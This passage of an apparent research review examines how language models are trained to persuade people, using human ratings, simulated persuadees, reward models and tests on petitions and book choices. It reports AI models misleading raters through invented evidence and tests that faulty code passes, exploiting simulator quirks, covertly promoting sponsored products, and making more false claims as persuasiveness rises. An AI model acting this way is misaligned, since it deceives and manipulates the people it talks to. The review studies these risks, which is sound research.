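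Learning from live people would cost more, because every update changes the persuader and old conversations gradually stop reflecting how people react to it. For example, 1,000 updates with 1,000 new conversations each would require a million conversations, which would take 150,000 hours and cost £1.8 million at the same pay. The supply of people might be a tighter limit than money. If the 42,357 people in the 2025 project had all these conversations, each would need to have about 24, and practised participants may react differently from new ones. A developer with its own chatbot would not have this problem, since its users already talk to it without being paid.

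### The October 2026 study, where fine-tuning helped

The newest training study seems at first to reverse these results. Dalmiere and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made a model more persuasive and that further training on measured rating changes added nothing. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which someone had removed most of its tendency to refuse requests. Even so, it still declined to make texts more persuasive. They trained it in three stages:

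1. Fine-tuning on web pages from conspiracy sites, which made the model comply.
2. Fine-tuning on arguments that Anthropic had collected for its 2024 persuasion study.
3. Identity preference optimization (IPO), using pairs of arguments for the same claim. The winner in each pair was the argument whose reader had changed their rating more, by over 2 points on Anthropic's scale.

IPO makes the model more likely to write the winning argument and less likely to write the losing one, but only up to a set margin. For each pair it minimises

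(log[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − log[π(loser)/π₀(loser)] − 1/(2τ))²,

where π is the probability the model gives to a text, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and τ controls the margin. With τ = 0.5, the margin is 1. Training then stops pushing once the winner's probability has grown e times (about 2.7 times) as much as the loser's.

The readers were Americans, and the ten issues ranged from statehood for Puerto Rico to whether social networks make people stupid. Each AI-written text was tailored to its reader's profile.

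| Text came from | Readers | Average attitude change (study's own scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral source | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama after stage 1 | 164 | 0.103 |
| Llama after stages 1 and 2 | 175 | 0.178 |
| Llama after all three stages | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

The second stage added 0.30 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. The third added 0.03, which was not.

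In the successful stage, the model learned to write like the arguments in Anthropic's collection, whether or not those arguments had persuaded anyone. Only the pairs in the third stage used the ratings of attitude change. The study is therefore evidence that imitating arguments can make a model more persuasive, but not that training on measured attitude change can.

Imitation probably helped here but not in the 2025 study because the models started from different points. A model just trained on conspiracy websites writes like a conspiracy blog, and training it on well-formed arguments corrects that. The Llama models in the 2025 study had already learned to hold a conversation from 100,000 ordinary dialogues and were instructed to persuade, so they had less to learn from examples. Dalmiere and colleagues did not test the original Llama, so we can't tell from their result whether the second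 stage made it more persuasive than it was before any of this training. Their participants also read fixed texts, while those in the 2025 study could argue back.

The third stage's failure is weak evidence against training on ratings. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a study with about 175 readers per group has a good chance of detecting only differences of 0.30 standard deviations or more. The reward model in the 2025 study produced a gain of about 2.32/16, or 0.15 standard deviations, which is within the uncertainty range of Dalmiere and colleagues' result (about −0.18 to 0.24).

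The training was also weak:

- Each pair seems to compare the reactions of two individual readers, so many "winning" arguments probably just had a more persuadable reader.
- The pairs came from the same arguments that the model had already studied in the second stage, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge.
- They chose the settings for each stage by asking another model whether the output was coherent or gibberish, so nobody tuned the training for persuasion.

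GPT-4's result is also odd. It was told to persuade and given facts about the reader, yet it did no better than neutral text. In the 2025 study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 6 points. One explanation is that the issues or the scale in the 2026 study were a poor fit for GPT-4's texts, which would be a reason to be cautious about that study's other comparisons too.

### Training on marketing experiments

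Companies have trained language models on measured human responses outside politics. They usually get these responses from A/B tests, in which a firm shows two versions of a headline, advert or email to randomly chosen groups and compares how many people click or buy. A persuasion experiment has the same design but measures a rating instead of a click. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) cites Angelopoulos and colleagues as having fine-tuned a language model on such tests.

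Models can predict from these data which headline readers will prefer, but in *LOLA* (2024) even the best fine-tuned models did so imperfectly. The paper describes a system for choosing headlines that combines a model's predictions with what it learns from live readers. In simulations based on a large set of past A/B tests, the system beat both ordinary testing and learning from readers without the predictions. This is close to what a developer would need for persuasion, an easy-to-run predictor that is continually corrected with live responses. But the system only chooses between existing headlines and does not train the model that writes them.

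*From What Works to Why It Works* provides the clearest warning about such training. Its researchers fine-tuned a model on A/B test results, and the share of the model's headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The model also used more hyperbole and a narrower vocabulary. Presumably "shocking" had done well in the tests, where it was rare, and the model overgeneralized from those results. To prevent this, the researchers give the model tested explanations of why content engages people, such as curiosity, along with the outcomes.

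A persuader trained on attitude scores could go wrong in the same way. It could learn that one statistic or flattering phrase tends to come before a large change, then use it on everyone. Best-of-k selection limits the damage. If 0.7% of candidates contain "shocking", only 8% of sets of 12 include at least one that does, so selection could not raise the share above 8%. This limit on what selection can amplify also stops it from finding rare brilliant replies, and reinforcement learning would remove it.

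#### Who has outcome data on a large scale

A/B tests require firms to run experiments. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* notes that most firms already hold huge historical records of what they showed people and how people responded, and examines whether those could be used instead. The risk is confounding, where something else affects both the message and the response. Suppose a news site writes calm headlines in quiet weeks, when 2% of readers click, and dramatic ones during an election, when 4% do. A model trained on these records would attribute the doubling to the dramatic headlines, though the election may have caused it. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method that corrects for such effects. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, likewise treat training on texts paired with readers'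 responses as a causal problem.

Social media offers even more data. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Singh and colleagues, who searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author, posted close together and similar in meaning, in which one tweet got many more likes. They found 1.57 million such pairs without surveying anyone. Comparing tweets this way controls for the author's fame and, roughly, for timing. A small model trained with the help of these pairs outperformed GPT-4 at making texts more persuasive, as Singh and colleagues measured it.

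These records are far larger than the 56,283 conversations in the 2025 study, but they measure clicks, purchases and likes, which have many causes besides a change of view. Ratings before and after a conversation, with a control group, are a much better measure of attitude change, and the largest known collection of them belongs to researchers. Among companies, those that run chatbots are best placed to combine scale with good measurement, because they already have the conversations and could ask a random sample of users the same question before and after.

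## Can simulated people stand in for human participants during training?

Developers without their own chatbot users can have a second language model play the person being persuaded. This model replies to the persuader's messages, then gives a rating or makes a decision that serves as the reward.

Simulated people have an obvious advantage in speed. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues' simulated persuadee took about 2.2 seconds to write a reply on one processor, and reading off its reaction took another 0.3 seconds. The persuadee's side of a six-turn conversation therefore takes about 15 seconds, while the median conversation with a person in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted 14 minutes.

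Researchers can also reset a simulated persuadee, but not a person. Liu and colleagues' persuader talked to each persuadee four times from the same starting point, and the training algorithm favoured the conversations that went better than the average of the four. This comparison removes differences between persuadees, which cause much of the noise in human scores.

Using simulated people saves less money than it seems to. The best model emerged after 60 rounds of training with 64 conversations each, or 3,840 in all. At £12 an hour, the same number of human conversations would cost about £11,000. But human ratings are so noisy that training a persuader on 3,840 of them would probably improve it very little.

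### Training against a simulated persuadee

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You took their reward from Bayesian persuasion, a part of game theory in which a sender decides what information to reveal and a receiver updates rationally on it. Their simulated persuadee picks one of seven stances on a claim, from strongly oppose (1) to strongly support (7). The reward is

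reward = (score of the stance it picks after the message) − (score expected from its starting belief).

Cheng and You trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to persuade Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested it on two other models that were not used in training. The table gives the average attitude change in the models it tried to persuade, in steps on the seven-step scale, after three rounds of conversation.

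| Simulated persuadee | Small persuader before training | Small persuader after training (better of two methods) | DeepSeek-R1, with no persuasion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Training made the small model more persuasive to all three simulated persuadees, by 0.07 to 0.33 steps, or roughly 1 to 5.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. But the choice of persuadee mattered far more. The untrained small model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1, the strongest persuader in the study, moved Llama. These results don't show which of the three persuadees is most like a person.

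In one check, Cheng and You had 45 people read 149 transcripts and judge the persuadee's changes of stance. The participants found these changes mostly reasonable in direction and size. Like OpenAI's paid raters, they judged as outside observers.

#### Reading the persuadee's probabilities

Liu and colleagues built a more elaborate persuadee by giving the model Qwen3-14B a hidden profile for each scenario. In one, it plays a head of critical care who resists a new sepsis protocol because he helped devise the old one, and who secretly fears that a change will reopen a review of two past complications. Its instructions also include rules about persuasion. For example, if the persuader repeats a strategy more than twice without progress, the persuadee should resist that strategy from then on.

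After every reply, software copies the conversation and puts three yes/no questions to the copy:

- whether the persuader understands what worries the persuadee
- whether the persuader is being persuasive
- whether the persuadee is more open to the proposal than before

The software doesn't wait for an answer. It reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no", then deletes the copy, so the conversation itself continues undisturbed. Each question gets a value s = p(yes) − p(no), between −1 and +1, and B is the average of the three. The reward for turn t is

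r = (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2,

where dividing by 2 keeps the reward between −1 and +1. In one scenario, a lab manager tries to persuade a senior scientist to register a study plan and replicate a result before publishing. After the second message, B was −0.98. The third message offered a 30-day plan with no forms or committees, and B rose to 0.45, so that message earned (0.45 + 0.98) / 2, or about 0.72.

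Each conversation also received a reward based on how it ended: +3 for full acceptance, +1 for acceptance with a condition, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model could add or subtract up to 2 for strategy. On 120 new scenarios, the persuader won full acceptance in 52.5%. The same small model, Qwen3-4B, reached 35.8% when Liu and colleagues trained it only on the end-of-conversation rewards, and 5.0% before any of this training. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models they prompted without training, reached 25.8%. Most of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended undecided. Outright rejections became slightly more common after training.

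*Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (August 2026) reports that language models give up correct beliefs easily. If so, a persuader can score well against them without learning anything that would persuade a person.

### Do simulated persuadees react as people do?

Posters on ChangeMyView award deltas to replies that change their views, so simulated posters can be compared directly with real ones. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, only one of which had earned a delta. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The best, GPT-5.5, was right 59% of the time and the worst, GPT-4o mini, 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

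No human readers took the same test for comparison, and some of that failure is unavoidable because whether a poster awards a delta on a given day is partly luck. But the errors also had a pattern. People were more persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals, and they agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with the posters.

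*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more cooperative than human ones. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 15.3% of people's.

A simulated persuadee can also be too hard to persuade. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared real people with a program that updates rationally on what it is told. OpenAI's o3 persuaded 66% of people and human persuaders persuaded 45%. Given the same information, the program would have been persuaded far less often. Training a persuader against that program would teach it to meet a standard that people don't apply.

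The simulated reactions also look too large. In Liu and colleagues' scenarios, B averaged −0.96 before the conversation with the trained persuader and 0.67 after it. On a 0 to 100 scale, that is a move from 2 to about 84. The commercial models in the contest with debaters moved people by about 14 points. The scales aren't equivalent, since two of the three questions are about the persuader and not the proposal. Still, 83% of the readings were within 0.05 of a certain yes or a certain no, and people's ratings are rarely so extreme.

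#### Persuasion by repetition

Moore and colleagues collected belief ratings after every message, so they could use a framework called PersuasionTrace to compare how beliefs changed over whole conversations in people and in simulated persuadees. In one test, the persuader only repeated a single sentence saying that the claim was true or that it was false. When an ordinary language model played the persuadee, this repetition moved beliefs by 7.6 points more on average than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, about whether governments should be able to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments left the persuadee's belief at 3 out of 100, while repetition took it to 92.

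The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues ranked the repeater and five leading models by how far they moved each of three simulated persuadees. The repeater came second against the ordinary language model, first against a model also given a map of related beliefs, and last against a persuadee whose beliefs followed explicit rules of probability. A persuader trained against either of the first two might well learn to repeat itself.

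### Why these errors grow during training

Suppose that a reply's simulated score S is the sum of its true average effect on people, H, and an error peculiar to the simulator, Q:

S = H + Q.

If H and Q vary independently across replies, and both follow bell curves, then a reply that scores 10 points above average in simulation has a true effect about

10 × σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_Q²)

points above average, where σ_H and σ_Q are the standard deviations of H and Q. If the simulator's errors vary as much as the true effects, half of the apparent gain carries over to people. If they vary twice as much, a fifth does.

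Most of the noise in human ratings averages out, but Q does not, because it stays the same whenever the same model receives the same reply. Running another million simulated conversations would only help the persuader exploit Q more precisely. A simulator is therefore a worse verifier than its speed and consistency suggest, and the problem grows with training.

In a small example from their own experiments, Liu and colleagues varied the weight on the belief reward. At double the best weight, the persuader's acceptance rate peaked at 58% during training, the highest of any setting, but reached only 30% on new scenarios. An analysis of the persuader's messages suggests why. Open questions about the persuadee's worries raised the belief reward the most but had no clear effect on acceptance. Spelling out who would do what, and when, raised acceptance by 16 percentage points but did worst on the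 belief reward. If two scores from the same simulated persuadee can diverge like this, scores from a simulated persuadee and a human can probably diverge further.

Both training studies tried to rule out such exploitation by changing the persuadee. Liu and colleagues' persuader won full acceptance from 52% of persuadees played by the model it had trained with, 75% of those played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5. It beat the untrained alternatives each time. This shows that the persuader had learned more than one model's habits, but it is weak evidence about people, because language models make many of the same errors as each other, as Chen, Chen and Li found on ChangeMyView. The new persuadees also followed the same written rules as the old one, and the persuader's instructions described much of what those rules reward, such as asking about concerns first and changing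 approach after a rejection.

The best evidence on transfer to people comes from training ordinary assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. One simulated user was a language model told to role-play. The assistant trained with it earned higher rewards during training, but people preferred that assistant to the original only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

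### Simulators that learn from people

Suh and colleagues made a second simulated user by fine-tuning the same model on the human side of real chatbot conversations. The assistant trained with this simulator beat the original 58% of the time. In automated tests, larger versions of the fine-tuned simulator produced better assistants, while larger versions of the role-player did not. A bigger model does not seem to simulate people more realistically unless it is also trained on human data.

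The benefit was largest for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and too small to detect for mathematics and programming. Persuasion is closer to the open-ended tasks. The equivalent for persuasion would be a simulated persuadee fine-tuned on what people wrote and how they rated their views in tens of thousands of persuasive conversations. The data behind the reward model in the 2025 study on political persuasion would suit this well. That reward model already predicts how people will react, but it doesn't generate their replies.

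In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), Yang, Jian and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan and several universities did something similar for selling. They fine-tuned a simulated customer on 10,000 samples of real sales conversations and report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real conversion rates (the share of customers who buy) across 50 product categories. That is impressive, but it shows only that the simulator can predict which products are easy to sell. Training requires a simulator to predict which of two pitches for the same product works better, and it could get every category right without being able to do that. Yang and colleagues then trained a sales agent that raised conversion from 22.2% to 24.4%, but the customers in that test were simulated too.

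#### Beliefs that follow rules

Another approach uses a fixed rule, rather than a language model, to update a simulated person's beliefs. Moore and colleagues represent the person as a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs that each have a probability. For instance, someone's view on whether social media make people stupid might depend on whether they think short videos damage attention. A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate claims, the rule raises or lowers the probabilities of the beliefs that each claim bears on, and a language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

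The simulated persuadee that resisted repetition also reacted more evenly to arguments for and against the same claim. A judge model that read conversations and belief paths scored it 81 out of 100 for being human-like, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the two simpler simulators.

That score should not count for much, because the judge is a language model and may model people the same way the simulators do. A stricter test compared predicted beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar views. The average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both simpler simulators, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. Using another real person's beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 0.151. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result, and the test can't yet distinguish a good simulator from a poor one. The network also needs a separate map of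 beliefs for each claim, and they built only 27.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use equations from psychology and economics that describe how people depart from ideal reasoning. One of these, Grether's model, can be written for a yes/no question as

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β,

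where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the answer were yes. With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule, the ideal. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 4, and hears evidence four times likelier if he is. Bayes' rule gives even odds, or 50%. A juror who underreacts to evidence, with β = 0.5, reaches only 33%.

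The researchers trained small models to follow such equations on trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, which cut the models' error by 26.5% for settings that had not come up in training. This error is the distance from the equation's answer, not from a person's, so the improvement shows only that the models followed the equations more closely. To compare models with people, the researchers used 56,623 real cases. They estimated α and β for each court session from its verdicts and gave them to the model as instructions. For the stronger models, this matched the real verdicts more often than asking the model to play a persona, by roughly 4.7% to 9.1%. Some of that advantage may simply come from having numbers fitted to the session.

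For training, the more useful result may be that persuaders Cheng and colleagues trained against a mixture of reasoning styles changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against ideal reasoners, even when the persuadee was GPT-5 mini. A quirky tactic that works on one kind of simulated persuadee gets less reward when the next one reasons differently. Mixing doesn't help with errors that all the simulators share, and a language model played every persuadee in this comparison.

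### Tests on real people

No published study appears to have trained a persuader against simulated persuadees and then measured attitude change in people. Liu and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation, and Moore and colleagues leave the question to future work.

The largest related test comes from recruitment. In *SimRPD*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a chat agent for the Chinese recruitment company Zhaopin that tries to get job seekers to share their contact details. They trained a simulated candidate on real conversations, generated 10,000 dialogues with it, kept the most realistic, and trained the agent on those. For a week, about 50,000 real candidates chatted with either the new agent or the company's existing one. The new agent got contact details from 4.4% of its candidates, compared with 3.8% for the existing one. If the two groups were about the same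 size, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

So practice with simulated people can be part of a system that gets better results with real people. But the simulated candidates only supplied practice conversations, while the reward came from fixed rules and a model of human experts' preferences, so the result doesn't show that simulated reactions can serve as the reward. The old and new agents may also have differed in ways unrelated to the simulator. And sharing a phone number with a recruiter is a smaller step than changing one's mind about the monarchy.

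*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) reports an earlier, much smaller test in which agents asked 15 people to donate up to $2 to charity. Each person had three conversations with each agent. By the sample-size formula used earlier, 45 conversations per agent give a good chance of detecting only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations. The researchers found donations so noisy that they also tested the agents on simulated donors, but those tests can't show whether the agents work on people.

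A proper test could copy the design that Suh and colleagues used for assistants, in which only the simulator varies. It would start from one model and randomly assign people to four groups. One group would talk to the untrained model, one to a version trained against a role-playing persuadee, and one to a version trained against a persuadee fine-tuned on human conversations, while the fourth would have a neutral chat. The issues should be new to all the persuaders, and every version should write messages of the same length so that length doesn't affect the results. With groups large enough to detect a 2-point difference, the conversations would cost about £18,000.

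The researchers should also test versions saved at several stages of training, at roughly £4,400 each. If the simulator is a good stand-in, the human scores should rise along with the simulated ones. If the persuader is learning the simulator's quirks, the simulated scores will keep rising after the human scores have stopped. The point where that happens would show developers how far they can train before they need human participants again.

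## Does measured attitude change track action and truth?

Ratings from real people avoid a simulator's errors, but a rating from 0 to 100 doesn't measure whether people act on their attitudes or whether their beliefs are true. A campaign that pays for persuasion usually wants signatures, money or votes, and the people it persuades have an interest in having true beliefs.

A stand-in measure can work well until someone trains a model on it, when reward hacking sets in and the model learns to raise its score without meeting the real goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists padded answers and sycophancy, where a model agrees with users who are wrong, among the common failures of training on human feedback. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a cleaning robot that can earn its reward by breaking its own camera, so that it detects no rubbish. The gap between the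 score and the real goal tends to widen as training goes on. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites 2023 research in which answers got predictably worse by the true standard as training on a reward model moved a language model further from its starting point. This is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less accurate once people optimise for it.

A model that learned to raise attitude ratings without changing what people do would not be a superhuman persuader in any sense a campaign would pay for. But a model could still become one by learning to raise ratings with falsehoods, and it would do more damage.

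### Petition signatures

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* provides the best test on action, in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Several of its researchers also worked on the 2025 political persuasion study. Each person saw one of eight real petitions, such as one to let asylum seekers work, and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. They then talked for about seven minutes with a commercial model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group instead talked about a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards, people rated their support again and could open the petition's website. They counted as signers only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and submitted the form.

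In September 2025, the conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. In March 2026, when the researchers used instructions written to produce action, the increase was 19.7 points. People in the first experiment also gave the petition's organisation about 8p more of their bonus, or 12p more when the bonus was £2 or £4. They clicked slightly more in the fundraising task, but that effect depended on a single petition, about child poverty.

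The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also collected the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight strategies.

Correlations from so few points are imprecise. The standard formula gives 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 combinations and −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight strategies. Pooling the two gives roughly −0.37 to 0.51. A strong link between changing attitudes and getting signatures is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one would also fit the data.

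Even if strategies' effects on attitudes and signing were moderately correlated, attitude change would be a poor guide for a developer who wants signatures. By the same rule as for best-of-k selection, a strategy one standard deviation better than average on attitudes should be r standard deviations better on signing, where r is the correlation. The eight strategies' effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points. Choosing such a strategy would therefore increase signing by about 0.4 points if r = 0.18, and by about 1 point if r = 0.5.

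#### Why facts changed minds but not signatures

Instructing the model to argue from facts about the issue ranked at or near the top for changing attitudes in both experiments. In September 2025, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by about the same amount as they did (12 points compared with 13). In March 2026, it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. The instruction that raised signing the most (23.7 points) described all the other strategies and let the model choose among them. Next came helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2) and leading them through a series of growing commitments (20.6).

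Across the versions of the AI, how much people said they had learned also correlated strongly with attitude change (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). Raising claim density therefore looks like a poor way to get people to act, even though claim density is associated with attitude change in many of the other experiments.

The most likely explanation is that the two scores reflect changes in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Supporters need a push to act rather than more reasons. The researchers checked whether supporters had run out of room on the rating scale, and that did not explain the pattern. Training on attitude ratings would give a persuader almost no reward for getting supporters to act, which is much of what a campaign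 does in the last weeks before an election.

All eight strategies still raised signing by at least 16 points, so a persuader trained on attitudes would still be of some use in getting signatures. There may also be less room to improve at getting signatures than at changing attitudes. The best strategy beat the worst by 7.5 points on signing, while effects on attitudes varied roughly tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a campaign's harder problem is getting people into the conversation at all. They also note that participants were paid and that signing a petition takes little effort, so decisions such as whether to vaccinate may work differently.

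#### Facts about what a donation does

In the November 2026 version of the study, Claude beat professional fundraisers by 14.7p of a £1 bonus (up from 10.8p), which shows that an information-based approach can coincide with action. Hackenburg and colleagues had told Claude to explain what a donation achieves, as distinct from giving facts about the cause in general. They tested no other instruction, so the facts may not explain Claude's lead. When people rated their partner on seven persuasive techniques, Claude beat the fundraisers on all of them, and its lead was larger for helping people make a plan (15.0 points) and drawing them into commitments (12.6) than for giving information about impact (10.3).

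AI had also beaten the same firm's canvassers at changing attitudes, so in that comparison AI was the better persuader on both attitudes and action. Attitude change may be good enough to tell a much stronger persuader from a weaker one, but too loosely tied to action to rank persuaders of similar strength. Once the easy gains are gone, training mostly consists of ranking similar persuaders.

### Choosing a book

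Companies can score a persuader on what people choose instead of on their attitudes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing freely would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

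| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting which books were promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
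| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who noticed no promotion count as zero in the accuracy figures. The effect was similar for all five models tested, and the labels did not reduce it by a statistically significant amount.

This is a good verifier by most of Wei's criteria. The result is a single click, random sponsorship gives a known baseline, and nobody has to turn an opinion into a number. The effect is also much larger than in most attitude studies.

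After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers had predicted that chatbots would raise the share who kept the book, but between 30% and 39% did, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers interpret this as a sign of real conviction, since people whom a chatbot had steered stood by their choice as often as anyone else. That seems too generous, because the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40 and about two thirds of people in every group gave theirs up for a dollar, so most of them can't have wanted it much. The chatbots may have been steering people between books they hardly cared about, which is easier than making them want one. A firm that trained a model on which book people picked would get one that is good at steering, but would have no evidence that it sells more books.

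The chatbots' tactics are another reason to be cautious about such scores. They wrote roughly 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and they added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Adding caveats and describing the alternatives flatly were more strongly associated with success than any form of praise for the sponsored book. A reward based on the final choice is the same whether the persuader gave people useful information or withheld it.

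### Convincing raters of wrong answers

The concern that training on human judgement teaches models to mislead is older than the persuasion experiments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training against a reward model that predicts people's judgements. They separately measured three things that developers often treat as one: whether an answer is correct, whether a person in a hurry thinks it is correct, and what the reward model predicts that person will think.

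In "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF", researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer, and to write computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. Where the model was wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 points for the stories and 18.3 for the programs. The models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people ran.

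A later check of the code weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, and that the reward model never received the story. When they restored the missing text, gave the reward model the story, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues reply, in a version of the critique posted as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many companies shorten inputs in this way, and that a hurried human rater can't check a long text either.

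Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seem to be right that the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. But the condition they objected to is normal in persuasion. In their corrected version, the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it against the story, so being right was the easiest way to score well. A persuadee in a 14-minute chat is more like the original reward model, which had to judge an argument without a text to check it against. They also think that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

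### What persuasion did to accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured the accuracy of 466,769 claims from political conversations with AI. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. On a sample, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

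The share fell when the researchers made the models more persuasive. Told to lead with information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The effects of training were similar in direction:

| Change in training | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
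|---|---|---|
| Reward model choosing the replies of Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models fine-tuned on successful conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Unlike the other methods, fine-tuning on successful conversations did not reduce accuracy, but it also did not increase persuasion. Selecting replies with a reward model reduced accuracy slightly. Reinforcement learning could reduce it more, since it can make rare replies common, including inaccurate ones.

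In the conditions that a statistical model predicted to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these figures gives about 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 on average, or roughly three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

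#### Were the false claims doing the persuading?

These figures fit two accounts. Falsehoods might persuade better than truths, so that selecting for persuasion selects for lying. Or a persuader that makes more claims might simply make more bad ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* has some evidence for the by-product account:

- The researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and its persuasiveness fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance.
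- Across all conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

The fabrication test is weak because the instruction hardly changed what the model did. If the model made ten claims in a conversation, an increase of 2.5 percentage points would mean one extra false claim in every four conversations. The adjustment for total claims is better evidence, although it is correlational.

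Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). Persuadees seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

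So false claims probably have no special power in political arguments. But if they work as well as true claims, training on attitude change won't discourage a model from making false ones. Any pressure to make more claims will then produce more false ones, especially once the persuader has used up its best facts. This appears to have happened in the figures above, where the most persuasive conditions produced 16.5 more claims per conversation than the average conditions. About a third of the added claims were inaccurate, twice the average rate.

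### Arguing for conspiracy theories

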